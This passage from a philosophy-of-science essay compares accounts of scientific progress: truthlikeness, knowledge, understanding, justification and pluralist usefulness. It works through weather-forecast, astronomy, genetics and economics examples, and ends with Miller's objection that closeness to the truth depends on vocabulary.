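| a tautology | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The forecaster is certain that "hot, rainy and still" is false, yet that forecast scores slightly better than saying nothing. Niiniluoto needs this feature to give Newton's mechanics a high estimated truthlikeness even though its probability is zero.

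With this measure, adding "hot" to the report raises its score whenever "hot" is more likely than not. Other measures require a higher probability. On min-sum with equal weights, "rainy and windy" scores 0.91 and "hot, rainy and windy" scores 0.88, so the report without "hot" now ranks higher. The longer report scores higher only if informativeness gets more than twice the weight of being nearly right. So two forecasters who agree on all the probabilities could still disagree about which report to accept.

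Niiniluoto can now distinguish real progress, an increase in Tr, from estimated progress, an increase in ver on the available evidence. Piscopo and Birattari argue that such estimates aren't objective, because they change with the evidence. Niiniluoto replies that every claim about truth has this weakness, and that the most we can ask is for the estimate to approach the correct value, under suitable conditions, as evidence accumulates.

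A more practical difficulty is that the formula needs a complete list of possibilities. The weather example has eight, but nobody can list every possible theory of gravity, and perhaps no one has thought of the true one. Niiniluoto suggests adding "none of the above" to the list and looking for new theories if that is the best option. This is sensible advice for research, but we still can't do the calculation, because we can't say how close Einstein's theory is to "none of the above".

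Theo Kuipers also defends the truthlikeness view, but he does not use the probabilities. His Rule of Success tells scientists to drop a theory, at least for now, when a rival has been more successful so far, even if both have failed some tests. Tambolo explains that Kuipers also wants scientists to keep looking for evidence for the dropped theory before they conclude that its rival is closer to the truth.

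Between them, Niiniluoto and Kuipers have a good reply to the charge that "closer to the truth" is meaningless, because they can say what it means and what evidence bears on it. They can't, however, give a physicist a number for the truthlikeness of general relativity.

### Bird and the lucky belief

Alexander Bird's main objection to the truthlikeness view is that it ignores whether scientists have good reasons for what they believe. He imagines a community that forms its beliefs by a hopeless method, such as astrology, and happens to get a series of true ones that nothing else supports. A researcher then shows that the method is flawed and persuades everyone to adopt a reliable one, and they give up all the old beliefs. Bird thinks progress starts only at this point. If progress is increasing truthlikeness, he argues, then the community was making progress all along and went backwards when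 it gave up those beliefs.

Tambolo replies that the astrologers made real progress but no estimated progress. Suppose they announce "hot, rainy and windy" on a day when the weather is exactly that. Their report has a truthlikeness of 1. But someone with no evidence, who gives the eight possible states equal probability, would estimate its truthlikeness at 0.5 on the averaging measure, the same as for a tautology. So nobody had grounds for accepting the report, and it was not irrational to abandon it.

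This seems right, but it answers only half of Bird's objection. When the community gives up its true beliefs, it moves further from the truth, and Tambolo has to call that a real loss. He could add that the new method promotes progress later on. Niiniluoto avoids the problem by saying that scientific progress applies only to theories that a scientific community has accepted with at least some tentative justification, which excludes astrology. But this makes justification a condition for progress, which is a good part of what Bird wanted.

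Bird also uses a real example. In the early twentieth century, very unreliable observations led the French physicist René Blondlot to believe that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. N-rays don't exist, but Bird claims that even if they had, Blondlot's "discovery" would not have been progress. Rowbottom, who at that time identified progress with the accumulation of true scientific beliefs, replied that justification is only a means to progress, and that scientists look for evidence because it helps them find true theories. Bird answered that progress requires knowledge. In a survey, Dellsén offers another explanation of Bird's reaction, that we disapprove of Blondlot's methods and so hesitate to give him credit for the result.

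Bird accounts for false theories by saying that scientists know them to be approximately right. A further objection, from Niiniluoto, is that we could say the same about a series of theories that was getting worse. Suppose there are eight planets, and astronomers claim there are nine, then ten, then eleven. "About nine", "about ten" and "about eleven" are all true if the margins are wide enough, so the astronomers could know each of them while moving away from the truth. Bird might reply that "eleven, give or take three" adds nothing to "nine, give or take one", but that works only if scientists know the margins.

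The history of genetics provides another test. In the later nineteenth century, Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity that relied on a nonexistent carrier of inherited traits. Between 1902 and 1904, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri independently proposed that chromosomes carry the genetic information. They had good experimental evidence from grasshoppers and sea urchins. But Dellsén (2021) points out in *Understanding scientific progress* that biologists in 1905 also had a strong reason for doubt, because every earlier theory in the field had failed. If that record was bad enough to stop them from knowing that the chromosome theory was true, Bird must say that the theory wasn't yet progress. Dellsén finds this hard to believe, and so would most biologists. Bird could deny that three failures are enough to defeat good evidence, but he would still have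 to say that a longer run of failures could stop a correct theory from counting as progress.

### Understanding, and new uses for old theories

Dellsén himself thinks that progress consists of making greater understanding possible. In his sense, to understand something is to grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on. For example, when someone pulls an object of mass m on a spring of stiffness k a distance x from its resting position, the spring exerts a force of −kx, by Hooke's law. Force equals mass times acceleration, by Newton's second law, so the object's acceleration is −kx/m, which depends on its mass but not on its volume. A physicist who works this out understands the spring better. On the current version of his account, science progresses when research makes public the information that lets people understand more. The information has to be accurate enough, but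 nobody needs to be justified in believing it.

He also uses the calculation about the spring as a test case against truthlikeness. The result looks like progress, even though it can't bring physicists' theories closer to the truth. It adds no content to them, because it follows logically from two laws that physicists already accepted.

Rowbottom had put much the same problem to Niiniluoto in a more extreme form. In Rowbottom's example, the physicists in some field have found the complete truth, C*. Their theories can't get any closer to it, but the physicists can still use them to make new predictions and find new applications, which seems to be progress. Niiniluoto replies that these physicists could enrich their concepts and look for a deeper truth. He adds that, for simplicity, he framed his definition as if anyone who knows a theory also knows everything that follows from it. Real physicists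 don't, so when they deduce something new, they move from ignorance to truth on that question.

Niiniluoto's reply about deduction is convincing about the physicists, but it raises a problem for the formal measures, which all give a theory the same score however many of its consequences anyone has worked out. To count the deduction as progress, he has to score what physicists have derived rather than the theory itself. Rowbottom also suggested that prediction and understanding might be the main goals of science. Niiniluoto agrees that they matter, but thinks that scientists can achieve both by seeking truthlikeness, whereas seeking them directly may not lead to truthlike theories.

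In Dellsén's other test case, margarine consumption in the United States and the divorce rate in Maine were almost perfectly correlated (0.9926) between 2000 and 2009. Accepting the true claim that they were correlated would apparently bring scientists closer to the truth. But it doesn't help anyone understand margarine consumption or divorce, so Dellsén concludes that it isn't progress.

A defender of truthlikeness can answer that whether discovering a coincidence counts as progress depends on the question. Niiniluoto allows C* to contain only the laws of nature, and we learn nothing about those from a coincidence. This gives the right result, but only because someone has decided that we want to know about laws. Dellsén builds a similar decision into his account by counting only information about what depends on what. He says it would not be too misleading to describe his view as the increasing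 truthlikeness of models of dependence, so the two views are closely related. They differ more sharply over idealisations, which Dellsén thinks can improve understanding even when scientists have a more accurate alternative.

### Stegenga and change in justification

Stegenga, in *Justifying Scientific Progress*, does the opposite of Dellsén, keeping justification and dropping truth. He holds that science makes progress if and only if there is a change in justification. One way to measure the change is to compare the probability of a hypothesis H before and after scientists obtain evidence E:

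P(H|E) − P(H).

A fall in probability counts as progress just as a rise does. In 1998 psychologists published evidence for "ego depletion", the idea that self-control is a limited resource that people can use up. Later, larger experiments failed to find it. Stegenga counts these failures as progress, which seems right.

Stegenga can also reply to Dellsén about the chromosome theory. Biologists may have lacked sufficient grounds for believing it in 1905, but the new evidence still made it more probable. Scientists can also recognize a change in justification at the time, unlike truth. Stegenga agrees with Laudan that an account of progress should allow scientists to tell whether they are making it.

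Stegenga's test case is Ptolemaic astronomy. For centuries astronomers refined models in which the planets moved on epicycles, small circles whose centres travelled around larger ones. They could predict what they would see as accurately as the naked eye allowed. But the earth stayed at the centre of every model, so in his view none was closer to the truth than the last. He thinks it absurd to say that these astronomers made no progress. Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from apparent progress, and on that distinction theirs was only apparent, but this doesn't satisfy Stegenga.

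Stegenga is right that the later models were no closer to the truth about what goes around what. But a model with better epicycles predicts more accurately where Mars will appear in the sky. Niiniluoto's C* can include facts about particular objects and quantities, so he can say that the astronomers made real progress on where the planets appear and little or none on what goes around what. This seems a better description of what they achieved than Stegenga's, which doesn't distinguish the two questions.

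Stegenga's account also has difficulty with misleading evidence. Each experiment that made polywater more credible changed the justification for believing in it, and so did each later experiment that made it less credible, so he has to count them all as progress. On the truthlikeness view, the earlier experiments took chemists further from the truth. If we care about scientific progress because we want to know what the world is like, we need to be able to say this.

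### What ordinary judgements can show

Bird and Rowbottom both rely on intuitions about imaginary cases. In *The Role of Justification in the Ordinary Concept of Scientific Progress*, Moti Mizrahi and Wesley Buckwalter (2013) tested what Stegenga describes as a large number of subjects to find which factors affect such intuitions. They found that internal justification, roughly the reasons that scientists themselves have for a belief, plays an important role. They conclude that intuition gives less support than Rowbottom supposed to the idea that progress is the accumulation of true beliefs.

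Stegenga takes the result as some support for including justification in an account of progress. Dellsén thinks that linguistic intuitions should count for little, because the question is which changes in science are worth pursuing. If people used the word "progress" for less worthwhile research, he argues, we should change how we use the word. He would test an account against our considered judgements about which projects scientists should pursue. Niiniluoto similarly doubts that Mizrahi's interviews with scientists, many of whom favoured the knowledge account, can settle what science ought to achieve.

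Dellsén and Niiniluoto are right that a survey can't show which changes are improvements. But a philosopher who argues that "we" would not call a lucky guess progress is making a claim about what people would say, which a survey can test. On this point the evidence favours Bird's account over Rowbottom's true-belief account. It much less clearly favours Bird's over those of Niiniluoto and Tambolo, who also expect people to withhold the word "progress" when scientists have no evidence, because without evidence there is no estimated progress. And how people react to lucky truths doesn't show what makes one false theory better than another, which is the problem that truthlikeness was meant to solve.

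## The case for judging progress by informativeness, scope and usefulness

Pluralists think that one false theory can improve on another in several ways, and that closeness to the truth is at most one of them. A new theory may rule out more possibilities, cover more cases or be easier to work with. On this view, how much each advantage counts depends on what the theory is for.

### Kuhn's five values

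Pluralists usually begin with the five values in Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. An accurate theory has consequences that agree with observation. A consistent theory contains no contradictions and fits other accepted theories. A theory has broad scope if it extends beyond the observations it was built to explain, and it is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. A fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

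Kuhn illustrates the list with the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. It was also harder to reconcile with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth at the centre of the universe to explain why stones fall. Whether it was simpler depended on the measure of simplicity. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain the broad features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

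The values are imprecise and can conflict, as when one theory is more accurate and its rival has broader scope. Kuhn did not conclude that the choice is irrational. He thought individual scientists could reasonably differ, and that the eventual decision of a trained community is the best standard of objectivity we have.

Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, tries to reconcile Kuhn with Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a theory T on evidence E and background knowledge B:

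P(T | E, B) = P(T | B) × P(E | T, B) ÷ P(E | B).

P(T | B) is the theory's prior probability, meaning how plausible it is before the new evidence. Salmon thinks scientists' judgements about a theory's "naturalness" or simplicity belong here. Kuhn had asked whether all rational scientists use one rule for calculating probabilities or several. Salmon suggests they could all use the same rule and still disagree, because they put different numbers into it.

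This explains much reasonable disagreement, but only by treating Kuhn's values as signs that a theory is true. Scope can't be such a sign, because a theory that covers more cases has more chances to be wrong. Scientists want broad scope even though it tends to lower a theory's probability.

Scientists may agree about these values more than Kuhn suggests. Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers, and found that the three groups ranked the virtues of theories very similarly. Schindler concludes that theory choice is much more determinate than some philosophers have claimed. However, social scientists in particular regard simplicity as a reason to believe a theory, while philosophers do not. All three groups prefer a theory with simpler principles to one that assumes fewer things exist.

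Even if everyone put the criteria in the same order, with accuracy above scope, we would still not know how much accuracy they would give up for a large gain in scope. An order that holds for theories in general also need not hold for every purpose. The list of criteria can grow too. *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) identifies at least twelve major virtues, including durability and applicability.

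### Why informative theories are less probable

The conflict between wanting a theory to be informative and wanting it to be true is a matter of logic. Huber (2007), in *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, builds a theory of assessment around this conflict. He holds that a good theory is both true and informative, and he measures the two separately. A truth indicator measures how plausible it is that the theory is true, so it must never fall when we weaken the theory. A strength indicator measures how informative the theory is, so it must never fall when we strengthen the theory. A single measure can meet both conditions only if it gives every theory the same value.

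If we leave out background knowledge, the simplest indicators for a hypothesis H are

plausibility = P(H | E), and informativeness = P(not-H).

P(not-H) is the total probability, before the evidence, of the possibilities that H rules out. Huber compares choosing a theory to buying wine, where we want quality but also a low price. One way to weigh the two is to add them and subtract 1. Since P(not-H) is 1 − P(H), this gives

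P(H | E) + P(not-H) − 1 = P(H | E) − P(H).

Stegenga uses this formula for change in justification, so a measure that seems to be only about evidence also rewards informativeness. However, Stegenga counts a fall in justification as progress as well as a rise.

The forecaster in the windowless office shows how this differs from estimated truthlikeness. Suppose she starts by giving the eight possible weather states equal probability. After the evidence, she gives 0.6 to hot, rainy and windy, 0.3 to cold, rainy and windy, and 0.1 to cold, dry and still.

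| Claim | Plausibility | Informativeness | Sum minus 1 | Estimated truthlikeness (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | 0.6 | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| rainy and windy | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| a tautology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| hot, rainy and still | 0 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.53 |
| hot, dry and still | 0 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.27 |

The sum ranks the cautious report higher, while estimated truthlikeness ranks the full one higher. Huber allows measures other than the sum. His main condition is that the more informative theory must score higher if it is less plausible by a small enough margin, and he also requires a contradiction and a tautology to score the same. Taking the fourth root of the plausibility before adding meets both conditions and ranks the full report higher, by 0.76 to 0.72.

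Huber wants his theory to work for refuted theories, because he thinks physics has progressed through a series of them. But once the evidence has refuted two theories, both have zero plausibility, so his theory can rank them only by informativeness. The theories in the last two rows of the table therefore tie, although "hot, dry and still" makes more mistakes in each of the two most likely states. The child's play objection also applies again, since "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" is more informative than "there are nine planets".

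Huber's two values explain very well why scientists prefer a bold theory that might be true to a safe one that says little, but not why Newton's mechanics is better than Galileo's laws. To explain that, a pluralist needs another standard, and the usual candidate is usefulness.

### Solving problems and setting them

Laudan's standard can be applied to refuted theories, because a theory needn't be true to solve a problem. It solves one if it entails an approximate statement of what we wanted to explain. Laudan judges a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. Newton's mechanics accounts for falling bodies, the planets and the tides, so it does far better by this standard than Galileo's laws.

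Shan (2022), in *The Functional Approach*, has a similar aim but accepts that Laudan's account, like Kuhn's, faces serious objections. One is that scientists can keep solving problems without making progress. A chemist who explained the strange properties of polywater would have solved a problem by Laudan's standard, even though polywater does not exist. Nobody has found a good way to count problems or weigh their importance, and many people find it odd that truth should be irrelevant to progress. The account also implies that scientists can always tell whether they are making progress, but they have often overlooked important work.

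Under Shan's definition, science progresses if and only if scientists propose more useful "exemplary practices". An exemplary practice is a particular way of defining and solving research problems, including its concepts, experiments and hypotheses. It is useful if others can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and generating new ones across different areas.

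Gregor Mendel's work on pea hybrids, published in 1866, is Shan's main example. Early in the twentieth century, Carl Correns successfully repeated Mendel's practice, and Hugo de Vries applied it to several other plants. They and other early Mendelians stated Mendel's laws differently, but all accepted his way of studying heredity. This approach also raised new questions about cells and evolution. W.F.R. Weldon resisted it, partly because he could not reproduce Mendel's division of characters into dominant and recessive.

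Laudan would judge Mendel's achievement by the problems his theory solved. Shan also counts the problems that Mendel's practice allowed others to pose. A practice can be useful before a community recognises it, so Weldon's rejection doesn't show that there was no progress. In *Progress in Economics*, Boumans and Herfeld (2022) apply a functional account to business cycle research, where economists developed mathematical templates and reused them on different phenomena.

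Shan argues that the truthlikeness view gives too little credit to better experiments and questions. He cites Justus and Wakil on conservation biology, which gives people the means to achieve ethical goals rather than anything like a theory of the universe. Niiniluoto could reply that good questions and methods help bring about progress but are not themselves progress. This is plausible for Mendel's practice, because we value it largely for what biologists went on to discover. It is less plausible for a method of choosing nature reserves, whose users may care more about saving species than about learning anything.

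The weak point in Shan's definition is the word "reliable". Astrologers have a repeatable practice that keeps generating new questions about medicine, politics and marriage. To exclude astrology, Shan must say that it isn't a reliable framework for answering them, and the obvious reason is that its answers are so often false. He does give truth a role, but only truth relative to a scientific perspective, which people working from other perspectives must also be able to assess. Niiniluoto complained that this makes the account a compromise with Bird's. Shan replies that more know-how and better-confirmed hypotheses are only part of usefulness, and that no way of running an experiment is true. He is right about experiments, but we still need some notion of a correct answer to distinguish Mendel's work from astrology.

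### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker argues in a 2020 paper on evaluating models that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose. In her view, this depends on the people using it, their methods and their circumstances, as well as on how the model relates to the world.

Suppose a town needs six hours' warning of a flood. A detailed model of the river that takes ten hours to run is useless for this, however accurate it is. A crude model that runs in five minutes and predicts the highest water level to within 20 centimetres may be adequate, even if it is wrong about the currents. An engineer checking whether the river is eroding a bridge's piers has plenty of time and needs to know the currents, so she should choose the detailed model. Kuhn's values stay the same across these choices, and only their weight varies. For Parker, the purpose also determines which of a model's errors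 matter.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that biologists can't avoid choosing by building one model that serves every purpose. He wanted models to be general (applicable to many systems), realistic about how those systems work, and precise in their predictions. But because living systems are complex and biologists have limited time, data and mathematical skill, in practice they can have only two of these qualities at once. A model of one fish stock can be realistic and precise, but we learn little from it about other species. Simple equations for predators and prey are general and precise, but they leave out almost everything about real animals. Levins preferred to give up precision and settle for results such as whether a population will rise or fall.

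Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the trade-off isn't necessary. The logistic equation for population growth shows what they have in mind:

rate of growth = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is the size of the population, r its growth rate when small and K the largest population that the environment can support. If K is enormous, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. The logistic equation therefore covers every case that the exponential one does, and it is more realistic because it allows for limited food. It is no less precise either. But a biologist who uses it has to estimate K, which may take years of fieldwork. Odenbaugh, in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003), defends Levins against the objection. If the trade-off comes from biologists' limits, as Levins thought, a few models that escape it don't do his argument much harm. Michael Weisberg,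 in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), reads Levins as being concerned above all with justifying the use of several idealised models.

### When a less accurate model is better

Levins thinks modellers accept inaccuracy to gain something else. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), and Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), go further and deny that idealisations are temporary defects that scientists would remove if they could. Elgin holds that a model's falsehoods can be part of what gives us understanding. Potochnik argues that scientists try to grasp causal patterns, and that a pattern is often easier to see in a model that misrepresents everything else. If they are right, a model can improve by becoming less accurate.

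Biologists who study natural selection, for example, often assume an infinite population. If half the copies of a gene in a population are a variant with a 1% selective advantage, that variant's share should rise by about a quarter of a percentage point in one generation. In a real population of 1,000 animals, each with two copies of the gene, chance alone typically moves the share up or down by about 1.1 points, which easily hides the effect of selection. Assuming an infinite population is very inaccurate for 1,000 animals, but it removes chance, so biologists can see the effect of selection by itself, and the result applies to populations of any size.

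Defenders of truthlikeness can reasonably reply that the gain lies in the true consequences the idealisation leads to. Here, biologists learn that selection of this strength raises the share by a quarter of a point on average. They don't have to believe that the population is infinite, and that assumption isn't what makes the result valuable. In this case, the accurate model of 1,000 animals has the same consequence, since chance is as likely to push the share up as down, and the idealisation only makes it easier to find.

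This seems right about what biologists learn, but it doesn't show that the idealised model is closer to the truth. On the truthlikeness view, the model is further from the truth but improves biologists' beliefs, so it promotes progress as a microscope does. Elgin and Potochnik would find this odd, because biologists keep using such models long after they know how to include chance, and the models make up much of what they teach and publish as results.

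It also matters which true consequences people want. When only 50 animals are left, a conservationist can expect chance to change the variant's share by about 5 percentage points in a generation, and it may eliminate the variant altogether. A model that assumes an infinite population leaves out this effect, which is the main danger for her. A pluralist can easily say that the same idealisation makes a model better for studying selection but useless for saving the species.

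### A bridge and the orbit of Mercury

Comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's shows more exactly what depends on the purpose. For an engineer's bridge, they give practically the same figures. At the earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's figure for gravity by less than one part in a billion, or about seven grams on a bridge of 10,000 tonnes. For a lorry crossing at 30 metres per second, the correction to its kinetic energy is less than one part in a hundred trillion. Engineers don't know the strength of their steel or the weight of the traffic nearly this precisely.

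For Mercury, the correction matters. The other planets pull on it, so its elliptical orbit slowly turns, and its closest point to the sun moves round. In the nineteenth century astronomers found that this point was moving about 43 arcseconds a century further than Newton's theory could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Some looked for an undiscovered planet near the sun. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity adds a further turn on each orbit of

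6πGM ÷ [a(1 − e²)c²],

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond. The planet completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

The purpose has to include how much error the user can tolerate, because the subject alone doesn't decide which theory to use. Someone who wants to find Mercury with binoculars needs its position only to within a degree or so, so they can ignore an error that reaches about a hundredth of a degree after a century.

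A believer in truthlikeness will agree with all this advice, and can add that relativity explains why Newton's theory works so well for bridges, where speeds are low and gravity is weak. The difference between the two sides would be clearer if physicists had discovered relativity first and someone had later found Newton's formulas as a shortcut. A pluralist would call this progress because it makes thousands of calculations practical. Niiniluoto could agree, on the grounds that physicists had learned a truth about how small the error is in ordinary conditions. But engineers would benefit mainly from having less work to do, and truthlikeness doesn't measure that.

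### Economics without a best model

Physicists at least came to regard one of the two theories as better overall, but economists often don't judge one model better overall than another. The economist Dani Rodrik says economics advances by adding models that explain things earlier ones left out. The World Economic Forum's *What is dividing economists?* (2015) describes the result as a growing library of models. For instance, economists now have many models of markets with imperfect competition but still use the older ones that assume perfect competition.

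Critics see the accumulation of models in economics as a failure to discard bad ones. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2025), in *Multiple Routes to Progress in Model-Based Economics*, reply that adding models can be progress, which they define as better explanations and predictions. They describe five ways this can happen, each under certain conditions.

| What new models do | Example | Main conditions |
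|---|---|---|
| isolate different causes | models of segregated housing based on mild preferences about neighbours, discrimination or inequality | the causes really contribute, and each model represents its own cause well enough |
| serve different targets or purposes | models of competition between a few firms | the targets or purposes really differ |
| test whether a result is robust | variants of Paul Krugman's model of where economic activity clusters | the models share an accurate core, and the assumptions that vary are independent |
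| offer incompatible perspectives | one decision treated as a gamble or as a game against other people | the evidence doesn't clearly favour one, and no acceptable model combines them |
| show that something is possible | business cycles produced by random events | the possibility matters and is a realistic one for an economy |

Economists keep more than one model of competition because different models suit different markets. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. In Antoine Cournot's model, the firms choose how much to produce. Each makes 30 units and the price is 40. In Joseph Bertrand's model, they choose prices and undercut each other until the price is 10. Bertrand meant his model to replace Cournot's, but Cournot's is still preferable when firms must fix their output in advance. Bertrand's is preferable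 when they can meet whatever demand arises at the price they set.

The last row of the table comes from Eugen Slutsky, who in 1927 added up random numbers ten at a time, moving one number along the series for each new total. Neighbouring totals share nine of their ten numbers, so the totals rise and fall in waves. These waves looked much like the record of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. Economists could no longer assume that a regular cycle needs a regular cause, though Slutsky had not shown that chance causes business cycles. He also argued that such sums occur in real economies, since a harvest depends on many days of rain.

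Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni think economists often fail to meet the conditions. They say that long-term progress also needs more accurate models, which come mainly from refining existing ones, and they are unsure whether perspectives can justify incompatible models. They think there is only one kind of progress, with several routes to it, so their paper supports using several models more than it supports judging progress by several criteria. Peruzzi (2026), in *Progress in Model-Based Sciences*, objects to how they separate the routes, calling it misleading to link refinement with replacing models and the other routes with accumulating them.

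A believer in truthlikeness could accept most of these examples. Cournot's and Bertrand's models conflict only if both describe the same market. The claim "Where firms fix their output in advance, prices behave roughly as Cournot's model predicts" can be close to the truth, and so can the matching claim about Bertrand's model. Economists who know both claims know more about markets than those who know only one. On this account, a collection of models improves as economists get closer to the truth about which model fits which case. But much of that knowledge is unwritten. According to the World Economic Forum article, working out which model applies where will always remain a craft, and an economist can be good at it without being able to state the rules. Truthlikeness measures apply only to claims that someone can state.

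## Whether closeness to the truth can be measured without deciding what matters

Even when a claim is clear, its distance from the truth depends on how we divide the claim into parts. David Miller showed this in 1974 by describing the same weather in two ways.

Miller kept "hot" but replaced the other two conditions. He called the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and windless. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so both vocabularies describe the same eight states. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, it is also Minnesotan and Arizonan.

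| Report | In the new vocabulary | Mistakes, old vocabulary | Mistakes, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy (true) | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 | 0 |
| cold, rainy and windy | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| cold, dry and windy | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| cold, dry and still | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

The ranking of the false reports reverses, although neither the weather nor the content of any report has changed. The distance of "cold, rainy and windy" from the truth rises from 1/3 to 1, and that of "cold, dry and still" falls from 1 to 1/3.

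Changing the vocabulary can also change a true claim's distance from the truth. "Rainy" has an average distance of 1/3 in the old vocabulary and 1/2 in the new one, the same as a tautology. So, measured in the new vocabulary, someone who knows nothing and then learns that it is raining has made no progress.

Estimates of truthlikeness also change. The forecaster in the windowless office gave "rainy and windy" a probability of 0.9 and an estimated truthlikeness of 0.77. In the new vocabulary, the two states that this claim allows are opposites, so their distances from the truth always add up to 1, and the claim's estimated truthlikeness falls to 0.50 however confident she is.

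Other choices of three yes-or-no conditions can produce many other rankings. Any such choice puts three of the seven false reports one mistake from the truth, three of them two mistakes away, and the remaining one three mistakes away. This allows 140 possible rankings, and a different set of conditions produces each one, though some of these sets may be very contrived.

Miller argued that translating a sentence shouldn't change how close it is to the truth, because translation never changes whether it is true. Popper's original definition meets this demand, since a theory has the same consequences however we word it, but the definition can't rank any false theory above another. The measures that give sensible rankings of false reports start by treating some facts as basic, and Miller's argument applies to all of them. On the φ-weighted measure, for instance, translating "cold, rainy and windy"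 lowers its score from 2/3 − φ/3 to −φ.

### Natural properties and ordinary alternatives

The ordinary weather conditions can be defined in terms of Miller's just as well as his can be defined in terms of them. For example, it is rainy exactly when it is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither. So we can't tell from logic alone which set of conditions is the artificial one.

A realist can say that nature determines what matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oddie and Cevolani describe the view that some predicates "carve reality at the joints" and that only these should count when we measure distance from the truth. According to the philosopher David Armstrong, we learn which predicates these are from developed science, and the basic terms of our best fundamental physics are our best guess.

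But we may not know which properties are natural. Suppose the forecaster learns only that it is raining. In the old vocabulary, she can conclude that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the reports differ only about rain. She can't conclude this in Miller's vocabulary, because if it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the report that gets the rain right makes three mistakes and the other makes two.

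Oddie and Cevolani suggest that the realist could look for evidence about the properties, such as whether they take part in causal relations, and then weight each vocabulary by how likely it is to be the natural one. Rain makes streets wet, while Minnesotan weather doesn't seem to cause anything that heat, cold, rain and dryness don't already explain. That is a good reason to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan". But "rainy" isn't a term of fundamental physics either, so the realist has to allow for degrees of naturalness. And even with a complete list of natural properties, we wouldn't know whether a mistake about the temperature is as bad as a mistake about the wind.

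A more practical reply is that the problem is harmless because no meteorologist would ever use Miller's conditions. This is true of meteorologists, but similar reversals occur with quantities that scientists do use. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity. Suppose two theories make predictions about the same moving object:

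| | Mass (kg) | Velocity (m/s) | Momentum (kg m/s) | Average error, mass and velocity | Average error, mass and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 10 | 10 | 100 | | |
| theory A | 12 | 8.5 | 102 | 17.5% | 11% |
| theory B | 11 | 11 | 121 | 10% | 15.5% |

Theory B is closer to the truth about both mass and velocity, but its two errors compound when we multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, while theory A's errors nearly cancel. So B is better if we score mass and velocity, and A is better if we score mass and momentum. Both lists are reasonable, because we need the object's velocity to know when it will arrive and its momentum to know what it will take to stop it.

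Still, when one theory is far more accurate than another across the board, we can usually rank them without choosing between ordinary lists. A third theory that got mass and velocity right to within 0.1% would get momentum right to within about 0.2%, so it would beat both A and B on either list. Einstein's theory has this kind of advantage over Newton's at high speeds.

### Do the two vocabularies say the same thing?

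Tichý denied that Miller's translation was a translation at all. "Hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one condition in the old vocabulary but in all three in the new one. Tichý thought that a possibility's relations to other possibilities are part of what it is, so sentences in the two vocabularies can't express the same propositions and can receive different scores without contradiction. If "Minnesotan" is merely an abbreviation within the old vocabulary, we should expand it before counting, which restores the old ranking.

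This removes the contradiction but has serious drawbacks. Two formulations of mechanics that physicists regard as equivalent might turn out to be different theories. Two groups of researchers could also observe the same wet, windy day and both conclude that it is cold, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Oddie and Cevolani find this worrying and conclude that a realist who wants to avoid it must say that some conceptual frameworks are better than others.

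Niiniluoto accepts that closeness is relative to a vocabulary. He says we are free to choose the language, but the world determines which of its sentences are true. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* (2007), defends a similar view by comparing vocabularies to units of length. If two people measure the same distance, one in metres and the other in yards, nobody expects them to get the same number. He thinks Miller's demand is as unreasonable as expecting that they would. We choose a conceptual system on pragmatic grounds, but once we have chosen one, the scores are objective.

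The comparison with units leaves out the most troubling part of Miller's argument, which is that changing the vocabulary reverses which theory counts as closer to the truth. Changing from metres to yards changes the numbers, but the longer of two planks stays the longer. A better comparison would be with distance by road and distance in a straight line, since one village may be nearer by road and another in a straight line. Both distances are objective, but someone has to decide which one they mean before we can say which village is nearer.

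Niiniluoto also says that before we compare theories in different languages, we should translate them into a common framework that extends both. This doesn't help with Miller's vocabularies. Suppose we score all five conditions: hot, rainy, windy, Minnesotan and Arizonan. "Cold, rainy and windy" is wrong about hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. "Cold, dry and still" is wrong about hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, dry and windy" also makes three mistakes, so all three reports tie.

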